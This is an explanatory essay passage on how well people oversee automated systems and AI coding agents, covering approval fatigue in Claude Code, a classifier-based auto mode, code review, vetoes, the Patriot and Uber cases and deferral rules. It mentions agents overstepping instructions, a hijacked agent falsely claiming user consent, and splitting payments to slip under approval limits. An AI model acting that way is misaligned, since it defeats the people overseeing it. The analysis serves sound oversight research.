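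### What approval rates show

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the share was 97 percent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue.

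A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. In the shop, a perfect clerk would approve 950 of the 1,000 decisions. The clerk who catches 60 percent of errors approves 951, including 20 errors. If fewer than 3 percent of a coding agent's commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, because a better agent proposes fewer commands that should be refused.

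Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do not agree to everything, although many of them presumably just wanted something else and were not responding to danger. But 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. These users had decided that reviewing each command was not worth the interruption.

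Programmers report similar habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they probably review requests less carefully than they reported.

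### Testing people against a classifier

To measure a catch rate, someone has to plant faults and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic did this before it changed Claude Code's default from manual approval to "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review by the classifier. Other actions, such as most shell commands, first go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through it more carefully and may allow it. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't sway it towards a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

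For the comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed.

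The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than any approval rate, but it isn't conclusive, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 13.6 percent probably understates what a careful developer would catch on a real project. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and some programmers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they pay less attention in controlled environments. The experiment also didn't measure how often harmless commands were blocked, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

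The false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's earlier tests, in which the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also missed 17 percent, about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Such cases are harder than the plainly dangerous commands in the August experiment, which may be why the classifier did worse on them.

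Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

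Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In this mode, users no longer approve ordinary commands before they run. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

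The evidence supports the change for people who approved requests without reading them, but there is much less evidence about people who did read them. Anthropic wrote in March that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People can do considerably better than 13.6 percent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the seven and wrongly refused about 6 percent of the actions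 the task required. The requests were few, used plain language and gave the amount or recipient. The people and tasks differed from Anthropic's, so the gap can't be attributed to better requests alone. Some of the seven actions were also a matter of taste. For example, 88 percent of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

### Signing off finished code

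A permission request concerns an action that is about to happen. Reviewers of finished work can take longer, test it and send it back, so they might be expected to catch a larger share of problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks.

Each programmer received code for six tasks. The code was correct in two, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Programmers could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the code over.

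The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was about as high when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not show which work needs a second look.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer went beyond the compulsory check, so few of the misses came from a lack of extra checks. But many of the extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code totalled a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases. In five of those, they did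 not recognise what the evidence on the screen meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Programmers fixed two other defects without a targeted test.

Experience helped somewhat. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but part of that time was spent on the repair.

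A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, the share resolved was almost the same before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent). If the effect is real, it fits Bainbridge's point that people monitoring a system have little reason to stay alert after a run of good results.

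Programmers resolved 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest, so 39 percent should not be read as a general catch rate for code review. They improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they were better at recognising a defect, but they did not check more often. Either the feedback or practice with the tasks may explain the improvement.

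### Signing off in bulk

Unlike the programmers, who were trying to evaluate the code, some reviewers spend almost no time on each decision. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

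Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepts for that diagnosis. Former employees said that when the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial in a batch without seeing the patient's records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Another Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

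A doctor without the patient's file can't judge whether a test was necessary, however alert they are, so approval fatigue is not the main explanation here. The speed also saved a lot of money. 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 5,000 hours at one minute each. The former executive who developed PxDx said individual reviews would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

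Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

It is not known how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a class action to go ahead. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning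 witnesses, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Each of these denials had a doctor in the loop in the strict sense, so an audit that checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong.

### Approving only what matters

One response is to ask for approval only for actions that are irreversible or have high stakes. If the shop's clerk received 100 approval requests a day instead of 1,000, they could spend almost five minutes on each. Errors that the shop can easily undo can wait for a later review, but a person has to stop irreversible ones before the system acts. If the selection is good, a larger share of the remaining requests will also be faulty, which gives the reviewer a reason to read them.

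People already ration their attention this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges, and 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access.

There is less evidence that shorter lists improve the judgments themselves. In Yan's study, one group saw only the actions that a model had passed on to them, an average of 10 requests instead of 18. The model passed on all seven unauthorised actions, and the participants blocked 54 percent of them, no better than the 60 percent blocked by people who were asked about every action. But the sessions lasted only a few minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated longer sessions by assuming that each request makes the next approval more likely. It found that a shorter list can also leave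 out harmful actions. A policy of asking only about amounts and new payees let attacks succeed at a rate of 0.31 per session, of which 0.25 came from effects that the policy allowed without asking.

But someone must first classify the stakes, which is itself an approval decision. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds over £100. The rule misses every wrongly refused refund, because a refusal pays out nothing. It also misses a large payment that the agent splits into small ones. In the simulation, payment splitting always worked until the policy limited the total, after which it never worked.

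Each candidate for the job of classifying has shown weaknesses:

- *Users* may avoid deciding. A third group in Yan's study set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that came back to them, and blocked fewer overall than the people who approved every action.
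- *A model* may misjudge what an action can do. Yan separately tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences. With a rule to block a whole category, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that belonged there. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11 percent, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent.
- *The agent itself* has the most information about what it is doing, but a hijacked agent can say that the user asked for the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that such a claim is no reason to skip a request.

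Selective approval can still make sense despite these problems, because requiring approval for everything also gave poor results. But the rule for choosing what to ask about needs its own checks. The shop could require approval for large refunds, cap the total paid to any one customer, and have the clerk review a random sample of all other decisions, including refusals. The shop could use the sample to estimate how many errors its rule misses. Reviewing the sample would take some clerk time, which should be counted in any comparison with other approaches.

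## Supervision with the power to stop the system

If nobody can read 1,000 requests a day properly, the shop can let the agent run and have the clerk watch it on a dashboard. This is supervision, in which a person watches a running system and can intervene.

A veto is narrower because it applies to a single action, which goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. The shop might hold every refund over £100 for ten minutes and show it to the clerk beside a cancel button. The clerk then knows what to judge and by when. With open-ended monitoring, the clerk has no such deadline and must first notice that there is something to decide.

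If a clerk misses the veto window while at lunch, a longer window would fix that. But a clerk who watches the dashboard all day may still not notice that the agent has begun refusing every claim with a handwritten receipt, and more time alone would not help much. If every decision had its own veto window, the clerk would again have only 29 seconds to review each one, as with approval.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do it. A halt button gives them control but doesn't help them understand when to use it.

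### The time condition

A supervisor prevents a harm only if noticing the fault, deciding what to do and acting together take less time than the harm does:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the start of the fault to when its effects become irreversible, and t(act) includes the time the system takes to stop after someone presses the button.

Suppose that at 10:00 the agent starts paying every refund twice. The clerk notices after 20 minutes, spends five minutes checking, and takes one more to halt the agent, which by then has handled about 54 requests. If the shop's bank sends payments in a batch at 11:00, the clerk can cancel all the duplicates. If it sends them instantly, that money is gone, but halting the agent is still useful because it prevents later duplicates.

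Noticing can take much longer than the other two steps. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from an American defence think tank, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Automatic safety systems and the operators reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to notice that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to notice that another valve was stuck open. A repair tag covered the indicator light for one valve, and the light for the other had failed.

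AI agents can cause harm very quickly. A command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it, so a supervisor can stop only what the agent does next.

### Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

Psychologists treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection. Each output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is, and the overseer intervenes if that impression passes a threshold. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two groups are for a given overseer:

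d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For a catch rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, d′ is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49. Someone who intervenes at random has a d′ of 0 because the two rates are equal. The formula assumes both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, which is only roughly true of real work.

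The measure d′ distinguishes an overseer who judges better from one who is just more suspicious. A more suspicious clerk catches more faults and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same. Better information about each case can raise d′. The two approving clerks in the first example both caught 60 percent of errors, but one wrongly overturned 2 percent of sound decisions and the other 5 percent. Their d′ values are 2.31 and 1.90, so the first clerk is better at telling errors from sound decisions.

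When faults are rare, most interventions are false alarms, even if the overseer catches most of the faults. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 outputs are faulty. An overseer who catches 80 percent of faults stops 80 of the 100 faulty outputs. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the overseer also stops 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 interventions, or about 14 percent, stop a faulty output.

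The overseer can improve that share by becoming less suspicious, but only by missing more faults. All four rows below have the same d′ of 2.49:

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faults stopped | Sound outputs stopped | Interventions that hit a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.4% | 90 | 1,130 | 7% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 56% | 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 27% | 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

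The last row has the fewest total mistakes, 83 compared with 515 in the second row. So a perfectly alert person who wanted to be right as often as possible would let 73 of the 100 faults through. If half of the outputs were faulty, the same person would catch 89 percent of the faults. The catch rate can therefore fall just because faults are rare.

A missed fault is often far worse than a needless stop. If it were 99 times as bad, the best threshold in this example would again be the one that catches 89 percent of faults. But the overseer would have to keep to that threshold even though more than nine in ten interventions were needless, which would be hard if colleagues complained about each one.

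### Staying alert

Attention also declines with time. It lasted about half an hour in the experiments that Bainbridge cited. The catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers fell during a session, even though they had a request to prompt them each time, which a supervisor does not have.

The experiment did not count false alarms, so its results don't show whether the testers' sensitivity fell or their threshold rose. The difference matters because a person who can no longer concentrate needs a break, while one who has stopped expecting faults may not be tired and may need a reminder of the consequences of a miss.

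John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for over 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a general asking in 2004 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He thinks nobody should expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods. Long periods of faultless operation make crews complacent, and when something goes wrong, they need time to work out what is happening.

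This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement. In a real control room, the effect of watching for a long time is hard to separate from the effect of faults being rare, because people who have watched for a long time have usually also seen few faults. But Hawley had given similar warnings in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's lead investigators later said that it had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003. Hawley says that such predictions are good on the kinds of error that will occur but very weak on when and how often they will occur.

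### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot crew approves engagements in semi-automatic mode and can veto them in automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, in crowded airspace where objects are easier to confuse. According to Hawley, the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to control directly.

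During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Counting each sortie as one opportunity for a mistake, the false-alarm rate was about 0.005 percent, yet two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, killed friendly aircrew. (These rates describe crew and machine together.)

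The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, unknown to its crew, and did not answer the battery's query. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification channel. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture.

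The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

Accounts differ on the firing mode. CNAS reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator authorised the shot. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list the shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board called the general operating protocol "largely automatic". The British investigators describe a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, which fits CNAS's version better. If that version is right, the operator in the Tornado case wrongly approved a shot rather than failing to veto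 an automatic one.

In either mode, the failure was that the crew saw the track but did not recognise that its label was wrong. CNAS attributes this to automation bias. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a more sceptical crew with the same screen and the same minute to decide would have had very little evidence against the label. CNAS's report also describes a success under similar pressure. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He was right, and his reason for doubt did not come from the warning system.

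After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval step, because nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile when it switched on, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

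On this account, the decisive failure was in acting, although nobody had noticed that the track was false. The order to prepare would still have allowed a second look if the control had worked as the director expected. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight.

US Central Command gave a different account. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If so, three groups missed the same error. Adding supervisors does little good when they all rely on the same faulty data.

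The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit could get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested in the war. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended manual operation.

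Human control did have some value in these cases. CNAS argues that operators could halt the system once they saw it had gone wrong, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the Tornado error many times. This is speculative but plausible, since a day after the Tornado incident a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.

### The Uber crash of 2018

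On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident report, gives the times before impact:

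- *About 6 seconds:* the operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.
- *5.6 seconds:* the system detected the pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
- *1.2 seconds:* the system determined that a collision was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking when braking could only soften a crash, and left the response to the operator.
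- *About 1 second:* the operator looked up.
- *0.02 seconds:* the operator began to steer left. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

Noticing failed here too, but unlike the Patriot crew, the operator could have seen the fault by looking out of the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. So the time condition could be met, but only by someone already watching the road. An operator who waited for the system to recognise the danger would have had 1.2 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 70 feet. (Arrangements in which a system asks a person to take over raise this problem in its purest form.)

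The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than the half-hour in the vigilance experiments, and investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator had put the phone by the centre console at the start of the trip. The distraction seems to have come more from a settled expectation that nothing would happen than from attention wearing out. The NTSB called the long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency".

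The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency also contributed. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one. During tests, it switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but the company rarely checked what operators did. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo systems, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These changes make it less likely that one person's lapse goes unnoticed.

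### From approving to interrupting

Some users of coding agents move from approval to supervision by choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for permission by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent ran for over 45 minutes.

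Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most commonly, in 35 percent of stops, it offered a choice between approaches. In 11 percent, it asked for approval or confirmation. These stops don't require the user to be vigilant, but they depend on the agent being unsure, so they don't help when it makes a mistake confidently. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments.

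Anthropic thinks experienced users changed their strategy, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), which also supports this because it is hard to correct work one has not been following.

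But there are other explanations. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can steer the agent by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt. If refusals are counted too, experienced users may correct the agent less than beginners. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has more to do with impatience than with careful monitoring. The two rates are also averages over all sessions, so they don't show whether people interrupt in the sessions they auto-approve. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

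Other Anthropic material suggests that some users are not watching at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes manual approval as a drawback because users can't "kick off a large task and walk away". In the company's data on other customers' agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

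The study is good evidence that people changed how they oversee the agent, but not that they oversee it well. It counted interruptions, and interrupting 9 percent of turns could be too many or far too few, depending on how many turns went wrong. Anthropic nevertheless advises against requiring approval for every action, because it says this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and has an interest in that conclusion, though its later experiment with planted commands does show how little routine approval can catch.

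Anthropic could run the same experiment with auto-approval on, and count how many testers interrupt a dangerous command before it finishes and how many interrupt a harmless one. Testers would presumably stop almost no dangerous commands that finish in a fraction of a second, however closely they watched.

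## Cases and control handed to a person

With deferral and takeover, the system detects when a person is needed, so this doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing that something is wrong. In deferral, the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, as the refund agent does with its 100 doubtful requests. In takeover, a person takes control of a task the system was performing, for example when a car alerts its driver to take the wheel.

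This saves a lot of human attention, but no person reviews an error that the system doesn't suspect. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) separates the two arrangements in much this way. In "human overseeing", the machine makes a prediction and the person accepts or rejects it. In "learning to abstain", either the machine or the person handles each case, and another machine step chooses which.

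The agent may have estimated its own reliability correctly and still made 30 errors among the 900 requests it keeps. If each request has a 3.3 percent chance of error, about 30 will go wrong. Any rule that lets a system keep low-risk cases will let some errors through, so the designer has to decide how many to accept.

### The cost of asking

C. K. Chow gave the standard answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong answer cost 1 and let asking a person cost c. If the system answers by itself, its expected cost is its chance of being wrong, which is 1 minus the probability of its best answer, p_max. So the system should ask when that chance exceeds the cost of asking:

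defer if 1 − p_max > c

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop £20 on average and the clerk's time costs £2 per request. Then c is 0.1, and the agent should pass a request to the clerk whenever it estimates its chance of error at more than 10 percent.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise defers. It doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, only that it is over the line. (If c is 0.5 or more, the system never asks a yes-or-no question, because its best guess is wrong at most half the time.)

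Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probability estimates are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that errors in these estimates worsen the tradeoff between mistakes and deferrals, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A shop whose agent is overconfident about refusals could set a higher confidence threshold for refusing than for paying, so that the agent refers more of its refusals to a person.

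*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes two reasons for doubt, ambiguity and novelty. A smudged date that could be the 1st or the 7th is ambiguous, while a receipt from a till the agent has never encountered is novel. A probability threshold handles ambiguity better than novelty, because a model can give a high probability to an answer about something quite unlike its training data.

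### Where the person is likely to be wrong

Chow's rule uses one cost of asking for every case, as if the clerk were equally reliable on all of them. Learning to defer drops that assumption. The rule in Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compares the two parties on each case x:

defer if P(person is right | x) ≥ p_max(x)

A designer can add a penalty for using the person's time. The person may have information that the system lacks, and can then outperform even the best possible model.

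Suppose an agent handles three equally common kinds of refund request and can pass any request to a clerk. The clerk gets 10 percent of requests wrong on average, and the clerk's time on each one costs 5 percent as much as an error. Someone applying Chow's rule would add these figures and set c at 0.15. With the same charge for time, learning to defer sends a request to the clerk only if the agent's chance of error is at least 5 percentage points higher than the clerk's on that kind of request.

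| Request | Agent wrong | Clerk wrong | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipt | 30% | 5% | Clerk decides | Clerk decides |
| Complicated warranty terms | 20% | 24% | Clerk decides | Agent decides |
| Damaged item the clerk can inspect | 12% | 1% | Agent decides | Clerk decides |

The rules differ on the last two kinds. Chow's rule hands the warranty cases to the clerk, who is even less reliable on them than the agent, because the agent's confidence is low. The agent keeps the damaged items because its confidence is fairly high, although the clerk would almost never get them wrong. With 100 requests of each kind, both rules send the clerk 200. Chow's rule leaves 41 errors (5 + 24 + 12) and learning to defer leaves 26 (5 + 20 + 1).

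To learn such a policy, a system needs past cases with the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible output, so that the probabilities of all the answers and of deferring add up to 1. For each training case with correct answer y, the system minimises

loss = −log p(y) − [person was right] × log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards deferring, but only on cases the person got right.

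Training both parts together can also change which cases the model learns to classify well. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of an expert who classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and may do badly on both. If it learns to leave the larger group to the expert, it can fit the smaller one.

The error rates in the table are invented. A real clerk's error rates are hard to estimate, particularly for rare kinds of case, and they change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly passed 82.74 percent of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning.

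Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to the person's recent record. It beat ordinary learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. A practical drawback is that the system learns how the person is doing only from cases that it deferred and somebody later verified. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered.

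*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on human-AI collaboration and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person.

### Asking when more than one answer is left

Both rules need trustworthy probabilities, which language models often don't supply. Conformal prediction is a way to use unreliable confidence scores and still get a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot's language model proposes several actions and gives each a confidence score. The procedure then goes as follows:

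1. Beforehand, the designers collect N example tasks with known right answers. For each one they record 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. They choose a tolerated error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. In a new task, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 − q.
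4. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

With 99 examples and an ε of 10 percent, q is the 90th score. Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.45 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has 0.8, only that action stays and the robot goes ahead.

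The set contains the right action at least 90 percent of the time, even if the model's confidence is badly off, as long as new tasks come from the same source as the examples. Ren and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that the robot completes the task by assuming that the person always answers correctly. Their robots needed 10 to 24 percent less help than robots using the comparison methods. A more recent paper, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), uses a score that penalises leaving out any suitable action, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user meant.

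It is easy to read too much into the guarantee. It covers all cases together, while a shop owner mostly cares about the cases that nobody checks. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derived the error rate for those cases when there are two possible answers:

error rate on kept cases = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer

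Suppose the shop sets ε at 5 percent, no set is empty, and the agent narrows 400 of its 1,000 requests to one answer. The other 600 sets contain both "refund" and "refuse", so they can't be wrong. All 50 expected errors then fall among the 400 requests that the agent decides alone, an expected error rate of 12.5 percent.

### The MASAI trial

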